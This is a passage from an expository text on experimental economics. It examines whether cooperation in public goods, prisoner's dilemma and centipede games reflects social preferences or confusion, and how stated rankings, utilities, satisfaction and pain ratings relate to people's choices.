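This calculation shows what a control condition adds to choice data. If we only watch people play with each other, we cannot tell how much they would have contributed without any concern for the others. The control condition provides an estimate, but using it requires a further assumption. We can write the two results as

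contributions with people = kindness + mistakes with people,

contributions with computers = mistakes with computers.

Subtracting the second figure from the first measures kindness only if people make the same mistakes in both conditions. We cannot check this from the contributions, because those made when playing with people can reflect both kindness and mistakes. If mistakes accounted for 35 percent of tokens when playing with people, instead of 28.6 percent, kindness would account for 17.8 percent instead of 24.2 percent.

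Houser and Kurzban acknowledge that the game may be easier to understand with computers, in which case they have underestimated confusion. Their results give some reason to suspect this. Over the course of the game, contributions fell from 62 to 51 percent of tokens with people and from 46 to 14 percent with computers, so subtraction implies that kindness rose from 16 to 37 percent. People may have become kinder as they played, or they may have learned faster with computers. With only five groups of people, part of this rise could also be due to chance.

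Mistakes and kindness can also occur in the same person. Someone who contributes to computers by mistake might still want to help people if she understood the game. Her contributions to computers show that mistakes alone could explain what she gives to people, but not that she is selfish.

### People who match others' contributions

Many economists explain contributions by *conditional cooperation*, a willingness to contribute more when others do. They usually measure it with the *strategy method*, which asks each subject how much she would contribute for each possible average contribution by the rest of her group. Her answers should not depend on what she expects the others to do, because the question specifies their average contribution. Around 60 percent of subjects say they would contribute more when the others' average is higher, as we might expect from people who dislike unequal outcomes.

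Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016), in *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, used the strategy method with computer partners. Their 72 subjects fell into the same types as subjects in earlier experiments with human partners. Subjects who misunderstood how to maximise their income tended to cooperate more, and the usual comprehension questions did not guarantee that subjects understood. *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games* reports that conditional cooperators in the 2016 experiment were more likely to misunderstand the game than subjects who contributed nothing.

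A selfish person who thinks the public goods game works like a stag hunt would behave like a conditional cooperator. In a stag hunt, the most profitable choice depends on what the other hunter does, so she would contribute more when others do because she expects to earn more by it.

The 2016 experiment mostly relied on comparisons with other people's data. Burton-Chellew, D’Amico and Guérin (2022), in *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference*, had 845 people complete the strategy method twice, once for human partners and once for computers that would contribute at random:

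| With people | With computers | Share of subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Contributed more when others did | Contributed more when computers did | 65% |
| Contributed nothing | Contributed nothing | 9% |
| Contributed more when others did | Contributed nothing | 7% |
| Any other combination | | 19% |

Only the 7 percent in the third row behaved as conditional cooperators should if they understood the game and cared about other people. Subjects contributed on average 34 percent of their money when playing with people and 30 percent when playing with computers. When the form already contained a zero in every box, 70 percent of subjects still changed at least some of the zeros when playing with computers, so they were not giving merely because the form invited them to write down a number.

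One objection is that people may be so used to cooperating that they continue even when nobody can benefit. Burton-Chellew and colleagues mention a study in which subjects who said they had treated the computers like people also cooperated with them more. This could mean that a habit of kindness carries over to computers, but a confused subject who bases her contribution on what her partners do might also say she treated the computers like people.

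They also reply that if people can apply habits where they don't fit when playing with computers, they can do the same in a single anonymous encounter with a stranger in a laboratory. That would make it unsafe to infer preferences from either kind of game. But it would also mean that play with computers does not measure confusion alone, since a person may contribute out of habit while knowing exactly what it costs.

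### The black box

Another way to remove concern for others is to hide the other players. In *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games*, Burton-Chellew and West (2022) describe a method they developed for this. Each subject decides how many virtual coins to put into a "black box", and is told that the amount it returns depends partly on her input and partly on chance. The box actually connects her to other subjects in a public goods game, and the part described as chance comes from their contributions. She does not know that her choices affect anyone, so she cannot be trying to help, to follow a norm of sharing or to match what others do.

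In the original experiment, subjects who did not know they were in a public goods game put in around 40 to 50 percent of their coins at first and about 15 percent by the sixteenth round. Subjects who did know put in similar amounts. This similarity shows that contributions can follow the usual pattern without any kindness. As Burton-Chellew and West recognise, it does not prove that the two groups had the same reasons. Uninformed subjects might start near the middle because they are guessing, while informed subjects might start there because some are generous and others are not.

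Bayer, Renner and Sausgruber (2012), in *Confusion and Learning in the Voluntary Contributions Game*, also compared the standard game with a limited-information version but reached a different conclusion. They found that simple learning could not produce the changes in contributions that economists usually attribute to conditional cooperation, and that confusion does not necessarily make people look more cooperative than they are.

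### Learning speed across 237 games

If contributions decline because people learn from their payoffs, they should decline faster in games that are easier to learn. Burton-Chellew and West tested this prediction in an analysis of 237 games with 17,940 participants.

A player finds it hard to see what her own contribution costs her when most of her payoff depends on other people. Let *r* be what each dollar in the fund returns to every player, and let *N* be the size of the group. By contributing everything, a player reduces her payoff by 1 − *r* for each dollar she has, and the others can raise it by up to *r*(*N* − 1). Burton-Chellew and West define her *influence* over her own payoff as

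*i* = (1 − *r*) / [(1 − *r*) + *r*(*N* − 1)].

In the four-person example, *i* is 0.6/(0.6 + 1.2), or one third. In a group of twelve with the same return, it is 12 percent.

The idea was first tested in black-box experiments with 216 people. When influence was 43 percent, contributions fell from 46 to 15 percent over 16 rounds. When it was 11 or 12 percent, contributions were still just over 50 percent at the end. In the later black-box paper, the harder versions ran for 40 rounds with simulated partners, and subjects did eventually contribute less.

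Contributions in the 237 games also declined faster when players had more influence. This relationship was weaker in games where players could see each other's payoffs, which makes sense if they can learn from others that contributing less pays more.

These results support learning, but influence is also related to whether an altruist contributes. In these games, she contributes if *a* is greater than (1 − *r*)/[*r*(*N* − 1)], the cost to her divided by the benefit to the others. This threshold equals *i*/(1 − *i*), so it rises with influence and is ½ when *i* is one third. The games with the least influence, which are the hardest to learn, are therefore also the ones in which a given sacrifice helps other people most and more altruists would be willing to keep contributing.

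Burton-Chellew and West compared learning with several explanations based on fairness or on the benefits of contributing, and found that learning fitted the data better. But they assumed that the proportions of cooperative and uncooperative players do not depend on *r* or *N*. The altruist described here violates this assumption, because she may cooperate in one game and not in another. This objection does not apply to the black box results, because no player in them knew that contributing helped anyone.

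They also looked at ten games in which each dollar in the fund returned more than a dollar to every player. Selfish and altruistic players should both contribute everything in these games, but the average initial contribution was only 66 percent. This suggests that many players did not understand their payoffs. Some may also have held back to avoid ending up with less than the others, because a player gains a dollar less than each of her partners from every dollar she contributes.

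### Information about payoffs and about other people

Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*, tested the two explanations for the decline by changing only what players learned after each round. Their 616 subjects in Lausanne played nine rounds in fixed groups of four, with the same 40 percent return as in the opening example. In some groups, players learned what the others in their group had contributed. In other groups, they learned only their own payoffs, both, or nothing.

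A player who fully understands the game can calculate her payoff from the contributions, so being shown it gives her no new information. If contributions decline only because generous players discover that others are less generous, showing players their payoffs as well should not affect the decline.

Contributions fell faster when subjects learned their payoffs. They fell from 49 to 18 percent among subjects who learned only their payoffs, and from 47 to 29 percent among those who learned only about contributions. Subjects who learned both reduced their contributions by about 1.5 percentage points more per round than those who learned only about contributions.

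The evidence for the other half of the argument is weaker. Burton-Chellew and Guérin describe the effect of learning about other people's contributions as small or negligible, because contributions did not decline significantly faster among subjects who learned this than among subjects who learned nothing. But only 21 groups learned nothing, and the confidence interval includes an effect of about 2 percentage points per round, which is larger than the effect of payoff information. Payoff information might also affect a generous player who understands the game, by drawing her attention to how much she is losing.

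The experiment also tested subjects' understanding more directly. Before the main game, each subject played a round with computers that chose at random, and 82 percent contributed something. At the end, Burton-Chellew and Guérin asked whether someone who wants to maximise her earnings in a single round should base her contribution on what the others contribute. Only 25 percent correctly answered that she should not.

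Subjects who answered wrongly were more likely to contribute to computers, but 49 percent of those who answered correctly had also contributed something in another round with computers just before the question. Some may have guessed the answer, and others may have understood it without applying it. They may also have contributed for reasons unrelated to maximising earnings. Contributing everything in one round cost only 0.30 Swiss francs.

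Fifty-four percent of subjects said that with human partners they had tried to make as much money as possible for themselves, and 6 percent said they had tried to make more than others. The other 40 percent said they had wanted equal outcomes or the most money for the group. If these answers are accurate, most subjects were selfish, but a large minority were not.

### Whether conditional cooperation lasts

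Researchers who see conditional cooperation as a real preference have argued that it is too stable to be a mistake. *The stability of conditional cooperation* (Andreozzi, Ploner and Saral, 2020) reviews this evidence. Urs Fischbacher and Simon Gächter used the strategy method either before or after ten rounds of the ordinary game, and found similar proportions of each type in both orders. They could also predict contributions fairly well from subjects' stated strategies and their beliefs about others. In another experiment, the proportions remained similar over five months.

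However, nearly half the subjects in the five-month experiment changed type at least once, even though the proportions of each type stayed similar. Even stable types would not rule out confusion, because someone who never discovers her mistake will keep making it.

Andreozzi and colleagues asked 134 subjects for their full strategies in each of ten rounds of a two-player game. The first player could transfer none, half or all of her tokens to the second, who could then do the same for her. The experimenters tripled every transfer. Everyone had answered comprehension questions correctly and practised against computers. At first, 67 percent were conditional cooperators and 22 percent always transferred nothing.

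Of those who always transferred nothing in the first round, 77 percent mostly did the same in the last five rounds. Of those who had exactly matched the first player's transfer, only 30 percent mostly kept doing so, and many switched to transferring nothing. Almost nobody switched from transferring nothing to matching.

Lower expectations alone cannot explain this change, because subjects stated what they would do if the first player transferred everything. The learning hypothesis can explain it, but so can a change in preferences. A person who has met several selfish partners may become less willing to return a favour even to someone who treats her well.

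### Whether training removes confusion

If confusion causes people to contribute, explaining the game better should reduce contributions. *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games* (Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher, 2023) tested this by telling some subjects which strategies would maximise their own income and the group's income. It found no statistically significant effect on contributions, and concluded that confusion about the best strategy is unlikely to explain the usual results.

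In *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) gave subjects extra training before they played with people or computers. Subjects contributed significantly more with people than with computers, and the distribution of player types also differed. Wang and colleagues suggest that the contributions subjects still made with computers may reflect social norms, and conclude that choices do reveal motives.

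The disagreement that followed was partly about how to measure understanding. Wang and colleagues asked subjects what someone should contribute to maximise her own benefit if the others had contributed 30 units in total, and at most 4 percent got this wrong. But Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024) point out in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments* that 74 percent of subjects in one of the two experiments wrongly answered the 2016 study's question of whether the best contribution depends on what the others contribute.

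Anyone who fully understands the game should answer both questions correctly. A subject might calculate the right answer for one case without realising that it is the same in every case. Strømland and colleagues suggest that she might also think her choice can influence the others' choices in the same round. They add that in an experiment with 2,042 participants, about 40 percent wrongly answered a question similar to Wang and colleagues', although these participants too had passed a quiz.

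In *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, Fosgaard and Wengström (2024) object that Wang and colleagues had no comparison group with ordinary instructions, so they could not show that the training had reduced confusion. They also note that subjects still contributed substantial amounts to computers. In their earlier work, the amount of confusion depended on whether the experimenter described the game as giving to a common fund or taking from it.

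In their *Reply to Strømland et al.* and *Reply to Fosgaard and Wengström*, Wang and colleagues argue that experimenters should minimise confusion instead of using it to explain cooperation. This is sensible advice for new experiments, but it does not show how confused subjects were in earlier ones. If subjects were no more confused when playing with people than with computers, their higher contributions with people are evidence that some of them care about others or follow norms that apply to people.

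### The price of a two-dollar card

In public goods games, nobody knows in advance how much a subject cares about the other players. *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition* (Cason and Plott, 2014) instead tests a common method of measuring preferences by using an object whose value the experimenters already knew. They gave subjects a card they could exchange for $2 in cash and asked for the lowest price at which they would sell it.

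The experimenter compares the subject's price with a price drawn at random. If the random price is higher, the subject sells the card and receives the random price. Otherwise, she keeps the card and exchanges it for $2. Her price determines whether she sells but not how much she gets, so she does best by naming $2. If she asks for $4 and the random price is $3, she keeps the card and gets $2 when she could have had $3.

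Many subjects named other prices, and many of their answers made sense if they had misread the payment rule and thought that a seller would receive the price she had asked for. Suppose a risk-neutral subject believes this, and every random price between $0 and $6 is equally likely. If she asks for *s* dollars, she expects to receive *s* with probability (6 − *s*)/6 and $2 otherwise. Her expected payoff under the rules as she understands them is

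*s*(6 − *s*)/6 + 2*s*/6 = (8*s* − *s*²)/6,

which is highest when *s* is 4. If the random price can be as high as $8, the same reasoning leads her to ask for $5.

An observer who thought the participant understood the rules would conclude that the card was worth $4 to her in one case and $5 in the other, and might decide that her preferences depend on the range of prices she sees. Cason and Plott note that the preferences they measured had properties that economists often cite as evidence against the standard theory, although the cause was a mistake.

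A utility function that values the card at $4 would fit her answer but not her preferences. It implies that she would rather keep the card than sell it for $3, yet she would presumably accept $3 if someone offered it to her. Her answers make sense as an attempt to earn more money under rules that did not apply. The observer has treated her mistake about the rules as part of her goal. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that we cannot separate a person's goals from their competence using behaviour alone.

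The same problem arises if we fit a utility function to a confused player's contributions. Suppose she contributes in the four-person game because she wrongly thinks contributing will earn her more money. If we assume she understands the game, we will infer that *a* is at least ½ and predict that she would give up 60 cents so that three strangers get 40 cents each. But she may refuse to do so when the choice is described to her in those terms.

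Cason and Plott could identify the mistake only because they assumed, as experimenters do when they induce value, that subjects wanted more money. Their experiment therefore does not test this assumption, which is called non-satiation.

It also does not show that misunderstandings explain every surprising price. People often ask more to give up an object than they would pay to get it, a pattern known as the *endowment effect*. *Game Form Misconceptions Do Not Explain the Endowment Effect* (2014) reports an experiment that used a similar pricing method and checked whether subjects could price an object of known value and calculate what their choices would earn. The effect remained among subjects who showed no sign of misunderstanding the task.

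## Experiments that ask players how they rank the outcomes

Cason and Plott could recognise mistakes about the $2 card because they knew what it was worth to their subjects. Experimenters usually do not know what each outcome of a game is worth to the players, but they can ask. If a player's answers imply that she should defect but she cooperates, she may have made a mistake, or her answers may have left out something she cares about.

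### Ranking the possible plays

Weibull proposed a procedure for finding out which game people are playing. The experimenter explains the game form, gives each person a role, and asks her to rank the *plays*, the complete sequences of moves that could occur. She ranks them by how much she would like each to happen, not by which she would choose, because part of a play is usually up to someone else. Darcy, for example, could rank the replies Elizabeth might give to his proposal.

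The experimenter then shows everyone the rankings and asks whether they want to change their own. If anyone does, the experimenter shows everyone the new rankings and asks again, until nobody makes a change or it becomes clear that the changes will not stop.

Players may want to revise their rankings because what they want can depend on what the others want. For example, the two people described earlier would each share money only with someone who would do the same. If their first rankings are alike, they have no reason to change them. But if one ranking is generous and the other selfish, each person will switch to the other's ranking after seeing it, and they will keep swapping in every round.

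In other cases no stable combination exists. Weibull imagines a younger sibling who always wants what the older one wants, while the older one always wants something different. He proves that a stable combination must exist if each player's utilities change continuously with the other players' utilities. But a ranking of a few plays cannot change continuously, so the siblings may never reach a stable combination.

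### Reasons to misreport a ranking

People who only rank the plays have no reason to lie, although they may have no reason to think hard either. If they also expect to play against someone who has seen their ranking, they may gain by lying. In Weibull's small ultimatum game, a responder who would accept $10 can claim that she would rather both players got nothing than take $10. If the proposer believes her, he splits the $100 evenly, and she gets $50 instead of $10.

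Weibull suggests several ways to avoid this problem. The experimenter can invent preferences for the other players and ask what the subject would do against them, but the subject's choices are then hypothetical. The subject can instead play against computer programs that act on other people's stated preferences and earn money for those people, but she may feel differently about a program than about a person. Or the experimenter can recruit several people for each role, pick one from each group to play, and tell the chosen players only how preferences vary among the people who were not picked. This works only if no player's ranking depends on knowing her opponent's exact preferences.

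Brunner, Kauffeldt and Rau (2021), in *Does mutual knowledge of preferences lead to more Nash equilibrium play?*, tested what happens when players learn each other's rankings. According to Healy (2024), in *Epistemic Experiments*, subjects ranked the outcomes, and their opponents saw these rankings before playing. Subjects who saw their opponents' rankings played Nash equilibrium strategies significantly more often than those who did not. Brunner and his colleagues found no evidence that subjects had lied to gain an advantage.

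Heilbronn University's *Nash Equilibrium and Mutual Knowledge of Preferences*, a summary of the research, adds that subjects were bad at predicting what other players wanted. Equilibrium may therefore have failed in some earlier experiments because players did not know which game they were playing. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Healy reports that even when players knew each other's rankings, simple rules based on the best or worst outcome a player could get predicted choices better than Nash equilibrium did.

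### Measuring utilities and beliefs

A ranking is often not enough to judge a choice, as in the stag hunt. Healy therefore measured cardinal utilities as well as beliefs. He kept the answers private during play, so subjects could not influence their opponents by lying.

To measure utilities, he used the method that gave Row a utility of 0.6 for mutual defection. For each outcome, a subject considered a list of 101 choices between that outcome for certain and a gamble in which either both players got $20 or both got nothing. The chance of getting $20 rose from 0 to 100 percent, and she stated the chance at which she would switch to the gamble. Suppose she switched at 60 percent when the certain outcome was $10 each, and at 50 percent when it was $15 for herself and $1 for the other player. Her utilities for these outcomes are then 0.6 and 0.5, so she prefers the equal division although it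 pays her $5 less.

At the end, a random draw decided which of a subject's decisions counted for payment. If the draw picked a question about utilities, one player's answer determined both players' payments, so she had a reason to consider the other player's money as well as her own.

Healy measured beliefs with a similar list, in which subjects compared a bet that paid $20 if the other player made a particular choice against a given chance of winning $20. Subjects also guessed which utilities and beliefs the other player had reported, and stated how likely each guess was to be right. Finally, Healy taught them to calculate expected utility and asked how likely the other player's choice was to be "consistent" with that player's own answers.

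In one experiment, 150 subjects at Ohio State University played five simultaneous games with two options each. In another, 64 subjects played the same games with one player moving first. Another 152 subjects played one of three main versions of the centipede game four times against different opponents. They answered the questions in the last two rounds. Healy calls a choice rational if it has the highest expected utility according to the player's own answers.

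### Cooperators who preferred to defect

In Healy's prisoner's dilemma, each player got $10 if both cooperated and $5 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got $15 and the cooperator got $1. About two thirds of subjects reported utilities that made defecting best whatever the other player did. Another fifth preferred to cooperate with a cooperator and defect against a defector, and a tenth preferred to cooperate in either case.

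Healy combined these utilities with each subject's beliefs to work out her best choice, and compared it with what she did:

| Best choice according to her answers | Subjects who cooperated | Subjects who defected |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 24 | 13 |
| Defect | 21 | 86 |

The answers clearly help predict behaviour, since 65 percent of subjects cooperated when their answers implied that they should, compared with 20 percent when their answers implied that they should not. But nearly half of the 45 cooperators went against their answers. For 18 of them, defecting was best whatever they expected the other player to do, so neither a mistaken belief nor an unusual attitude to risk can explain their choice.

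Healy suggests that these subjects wanted to cooperate for its own sake, not for the money it would bring either player. This may be true of some of them, but it cannot explain the 13 subjects who defected when their answers favoured cooperation. Only 14 subjects reported utilities that made cooperating best in every case, and six of them were among these 13 defectors. Careless answers or choices would produce mismatches in both directions. Since most subjects reported selfish utilities, even a modest rate of error among them would produce a fair number of apparently irrational cooperators.

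### Why selfish players pass

In Healy's centipede games, two players took turns choosing whether to end the game or pass. In the version where passing cost least, a player who reached the third move could end the game with $17 for herself and $14 for her opponent. If she passed and he ended it, she got $16 and he got $20. An altruist who valued a dollar for him at more than a sixth of a dollar for herself would therefore rather pass, even if he then ended the game.

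A selfish player may also pass, because if her opponent passes too, she can end the game at the fifth move with $22. Passing risks $1 to gain $5, so if she is risk neutral, she should expect to gain by passing when she thinks he will pass with a probability above 1/6. If enough opponents are altruists, passing is her best choice, and it does not mean that she has failed to reason backwards from the end.

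Healy varied how much a player risked by passing:

| | Loss if the opponent then ends the game | Gain if he passes and she ends it | Decision points with altruistic preferences | Results in the final round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Low cost** | $1 | $5 | 44% | No game ended in the first three moves |
| **High cost** | $2 | $1 | 9% | More than two thirds ended in the first two moves |
| **Winner takes nearly all** | All but $1 | $4 | 9% | 68% ended at the first move |

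Players have "altruistic preferences" here if their reported utilities made passing the best choice whatever their opponent did next. In the low-cost version, these players passed 90 percent of the time. The altruists alone therefore gave everyone else about a 39 percent chance of facing an opponent who would pass, and 55 percent of the other players thought the chance was higher.

This supports Healy's explanation that selfish players passed because they correctly expected many opponents to pass too. But comparing the versions does not measure how much the altruists mattered, because a selfish, risk-neutral player would have been more reluctant to pass in the high-cost version even with the same number of altruists. In that version, she would pass only if she thought the chance of her opponent passing was above 2/3.

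There is also less evidence about why selfish players expected their opponents to pass. When Healy asked players for their opponent's most likely utilities, selfish players usually guessed that the opponent was selfish too. They may still have thought that a large minority of players were altruists, but Healy did not ask for enough information to tell. Another possibility is that they expected selfish opponents to pass by mistake. In that case, players who thought their opponent less rational should have been more confident that the opponent would pass. They were less confident, but the relationship was too weak to be statistically significant.

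### Choices under uncertainty about the other player

In another of Healy's games, Row had an option that paid her more whatever Column did, and all 75 row players chose it. Column could then get $15 by choosing Right or $5 by choosing Left. If Row had chosen her other option, Column would have got $1 from Right and $10 from Left.

Sixty-seven column players reported selfish utilities. All were confident enough in Row that Right was their best choice, yet 14 chose Left. When column players could see Row's move first, 28 of 30 chose Right, and Healy classified only one of the 30 as irrational.

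He collected utilities in the same way in both versions, so if the 14 players had misreported how they felt about the money, a similar proportion of mismatches should have appeared when Column moved second. It seems more likely that they reacted to the uncertainty. They may have been more worried about the $1 outcome than expected utility theory allows, or they may have been less sure of Row than they said, in which case the measure of beliefs was at fault.

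Healy compared every pair of the five simultaneous games and found no significant correlation between acting against one's answers in one game and doing so in the other. The mismatches therefore don't all seem to come from a few careless people, who should have acted against their answers in several games. The explanation may differ from game to game, or most people may occasionally make a mistake.

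### Rankings in more complicated games

Alempaki, Colman and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating the failure to best respond in experimental games*, tried to make it as easy as possible for people to act on their own rankings and estimates. At the University of Nottingham, 100 subjects played eight games with three options for each player. Before choosing, subjects ranked the possible pairs of payoffs, which ranged from nothing to £10 for each player, and then estimated how many of the ten people in the other role would choose each option. Their answers stayed on the screen while they chose.

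Subjects chose the option with the highest expected payoff for themselves 54 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random choice. Allowing for two degrees of risk aversion left the figure at 54 percent. It rose only to 57 percent when Alempaki and colleagues used the subjects' own rankings of the outcomes instead of their payoffs.

The improvement came almost entirely from the 44 subjects whose rankings showed a dislike of unequal payoffs. Their choices fitted their rankings 61 percent of the time and their own payoffs 54 percent of the time. For the 55 subjects whose rankings appeared selfish, the figure was 55 percent by either measure. The rankings therefore reflected a real concern for other people, but it explained few of the choices that had looked like mistakes.

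However, some of the remaining mismatches may be due to how the researchers used the rankings. For each option, they averaged the ranks of the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely the subject thought each outcome was. This treats the step from first to second place as equal to the step from eighth to ninth. Suppose one option is equally likely to lead to a subject's second or eighth choice, and another to her fourth or fifth. Their average ranks are 5 and 4.5, so this method favours the second option. But if she values her second choice highly and hardly distinguishes between her fourth and eighth, the first option is better for her.

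Subjects made fewer mistakes when mistakes were costly. Those who did not choose the option with the highest expected payoff gave up £2 on average if that choice counted. But each choice had only a one in 24 chance of counting, because one random draw selected one of the eight games and another selected one of the three tasks, so the expected loss averaged about 8 pence. Subjects were also less likely to make the best choice when it risked the game's lowest payoff, much like Healy's column players who avoided the $1 outcome.

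### Declared satisfaction

Experimenters can also ask how satisfied players would be with each outcome. Veszteg and Funaki (2018), in *Monetary payoffs and utility in laboratory experiments*, repeatedly asked this of people playing simple two-person games, and also asked what they expected their opponents to do. They then compared the game implied by a participant's stated satisfaction with the game implied by the monetary payoffs.

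Players' rankings of the outcomes by satisfaction differed from the rankings by money in 40 to 80 percent of cases. Most participants (57 percent) tried to earn as much money as possible and tended to see the games as the experimenters intended. Another 27 percent consistently saw the games differently and acted accordingly. With experience, participants' satisfaction matched the money more closely, but a difference remained.

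These results are further evidence against assuming that the monotonic link holds for every laboratory participant. But they do not show how many participants had unusual preferences, because someone who misread the payoff table may also report satisfaction that does not match the money. The improvement with experience suggests that some participants misunderstood the games at first, although their preferences may also have changed.

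Stated satisfaction may also differ from preference. A player might expect to feel better if both players get $2 than if she wins $3 and a stranger gets nothing, and still want the $3. Healy's questions reduce this problem by making subjects choose between an outcome and a gamble, but they measure only what players want when someone offers them the outcomes outside the game.

### How asking affects play

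Healy identifies two obstacles to testing whether people act on their preferences. One is that asking players questions may change how they play, and playing may change how they answer.

He reran several of the experiments without his questions to find out whether asking them had affected choices. In the prisoner's dilemma, 30 percent of subjects cooperated when asked the questions and 33 percent when not asked. The centipede games he reran ended at similar points with and without the questions. Alempaki and colleagues found no significant difference between their subjects and 94 others who played the same games without ranking anything or stating beliefs.

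The exception was a game in which Row and Column each earned more if they coordinated, but preferred to coordinate on different outcomes. The share of row players who chose the option that could lead to their favourite outcome was 93 percent with the questions and 63 percent without them.

This matters because many of the apparently irrational choices came from this game. The answers of 53 selfish column players implied that they should give way to Row. These players typically thought there was a 90 percent chance that Row would insist, yet 27 of them did not give way. Healy argues that questions make people think more carefully, so ordinary experiments probably contain at least as much irrational play as his. But in this game the questions may have made players more stubborn, and so produced some of the behaviour he was trying to measure.

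It is harder to tell whether playing affects the answers. In the two-option games, the questions and the choice were on the same page, and subjects could complete them in any order. Some may have chosen first and then given answers that justified the choice. An experimenter could avoid this by asking people who won't play, but Healy points out that spectators may see the game quite differently.

### Caring about more than the outcome

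The other obstacle is that players may care about how they reach an outcome. Healy gives an example in which Row can choose Up and get $5 for certain, or choose Down and get either $100 or $5, depending on what Column does. Column gets $5 in every case. Row can blame only herself if she chooses Up and then learns that Down would have paid $100, but she can blame Column if she chooses Down and gets $5. She may feel differently about these two results, but an experimenter who asks her to rank "$5 each" gets a single answer for both.

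Weibull's procedure lets Row rank these plays separately, but Healy doubts that an experimenter can give her a reason to answer truthfully. If she intends to choose Down, the experimenter cannot pay her as though she had chosen Up in the same game. He could ask what choosing Up itself is worth to her, but her answer would have consequences only if he sometimes made her choose Up. Column would know this and might play differently.

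When one player moved first in the prisoner's dilemma, second movers reported more selfish utilities after the first mover had defected. Healy thinks many of them waited to see the first mover's choice before answering. If so, their feelings about the same amounts of money depended on how the other player had behaved, just as responders' willingness to accept $10 can depend on what else the proposer could have offered.

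The 18 cooperators who said they preferred the results of defecting may therefore have chosen correctly or made a mistake. Suppose a player values cooperating itself at *b*, on top of the utilities she reported for the outcomes. If *b* is greater than the utility she expects to lose by cooperating, she has made the right choice, and the questions failed to measure part of what she wanted. If *b* is zero and she reported her utilities correctly, she has made a mistake. Healy prefers the first interpretation, but the experiment does not measure *b* separately from the choice that *b* is supposed to explain.

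Raising the cost of cooperating would not distinguish between the two, since people may abandon a principle when more money is at stake, and may also take more care to avoid mistakes. The second movers' choices are more informative. Every second mover who saw the first mover defect also defected, although there were only about 20 of them. If people valued cooperating regardless of what the other player did, some of these second movers should have cooperated. A wish to cooperate for its own sake could still explain the 18 choices, but only if that wish disappears once a player knows that the other has defected.

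## Reported satisfaction, response times and brain activity

Healy could not tell whether his 18 puzzling cooperators valued cooperating for its own sake or had made a mistake. Other evidence might help, such as how people say they feel, how long they take to decide, or their brain activity. But researchers can learn about a person's utility function from such a measurement only if they know how it relates to her preferences, and they often have to work this out from her choices.

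### Pleasure and choice

The philosopher Jeremy Bentham used the word "utility" for pleasure and pain. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, call this *experienced utility*. Economists now usually use the word for the weight an outcome has in a person's decisions, which Kahneman et al. call *decision utility*.

Their example is a man with severe amnesia who owns two toasters. One gives him a painful shock whenever he takes out the toast, but he has forgotten it by the next morning, so he is indifferent between the two. The toasters have the same decision utility for him but very different experienced utilities. An observer who saw only his choices would conclude that he did not mind the shock.

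One reason economists have given for ignoring experienced utility is that nobody can observe it. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin reply that psychologists have long measured private sensations such as loudness by asking people to rate them. The ratings change with the physical stimulus in an orderly way that is similar for different people, as do ratings of the pleasure of sweet drinks and the pain of electric shocks. Researchers can collect these ratings, and compare them with facial expressions and other bodily signs, without any data on choices.

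The other reason is that choices already reveal experienced utility, because rational people who want pleasure will choose whatever gives them the most of it. Researchers can test experimentally whether people do choose this way.

### Choosing the longer trial

Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, asked 32 male students to put one hand in painfully cold water for a short trial and the other hand for a long trial. In the short trial, the hand stayed in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. The long trial began the same way, but the hand stayed in for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to about 15°C, which most students found less painful but still unpleasant. The students continuously recorded their discomfort with a dial and later chose which trial to repeat.

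Twenty-two of the 32 chose the long trial. Their discomfort after 60 seconds had been almost the same in both trials, so the long one contained all the pain of the short one and more. Of the 21 students whose discomfort clearly fell during the last 30 seconds, 17 chose the long trial, compared with five of the other 11. In a second experiment without the dial, 24 of 37 students chose the long trial, so the preference did not depend on recording discomfort.

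Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues propose that people judge a painful episode roughly by averaging its worst moment and its end, and give little weight to how long it lasted. Most students knew which trial had been longer, but on average they remembered the longer one as less uncomfortable overall. They did not seem to want more pain, since they all took their hands out as soon as they could. The researchers call the choice a mistake. They doubt that a student offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would have kept his hand in the water, but they did not test this.

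A utility function fitted to these choices would give the long trial the higher number, which suggests that the extra 30 seconds were worth having. The dial readings, which do not come from choices, are evidence against this. Even imprecise readings of pain would be enough, because we only need to know that the last 30 seconds were unpleasant.

But we also have to assume that the students wanted as little pain as possible, and we cannot confirm this from the dial. Someone might reasonably prefer a more painful experience that leaves a better memory. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin accept a similar limit and apply their analysis only where a separate value judgement makes pleasure and pain the relevant standard.

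### Expected happiness and choice

People may also choose something that they do not expect to make them happiest, because they want other things besides happiness. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, asked 2,699 people about imaginary decisions. In one, a job paying $80,000 a year allowed seven and a half hours of sleep a night, while a job paying $140,000 allowed only six. Most respondents said both which job they would choose and which would make them happier or more satisfied:

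| Respondents | Sleep for both | Income for both | Happier with sleep, would choose income | Happier with income, would choose sleep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients in a Denver waiting room | 58% | 29% | 12% | 1% |
| National telephone sample | 74% | 18% | 7% | 1% |
| Cornell University students | 29% | 46% | 23% | 1% |

(The figures for students leave out those who expected no difference in happiness.)

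Across all the decisions, the two answers agreed 83 percent of the time. In this example, nearly everyone whose answers differed would choose the income. If the disagreements came from people being equally careless about both questions, they should have been about as common in each direction. In all seven decisions that set money against something else, respondents favoured money more when choosing than when predicting their happiness.

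The gap was even larger when students considered whether to follow their interests or a more practical career path. Thirty-five percent thought following their interests would make them happier but would choose the practical path, and only 3 percent said the reverse. When the choice was between an apple and an orange, where little besides enjoyment was at stake, only 5 percent would choose differently from what they thought would make them happier.

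Benjamin and colleagues also asked students how each option would affect other parts of their lives. The student's own happiness was by far the best single predictor of choices, but a sense of purpose, control over one's life, family happiness and social status also helped to explain them. A person can therefore know what would make her happiest and still prefer something else.

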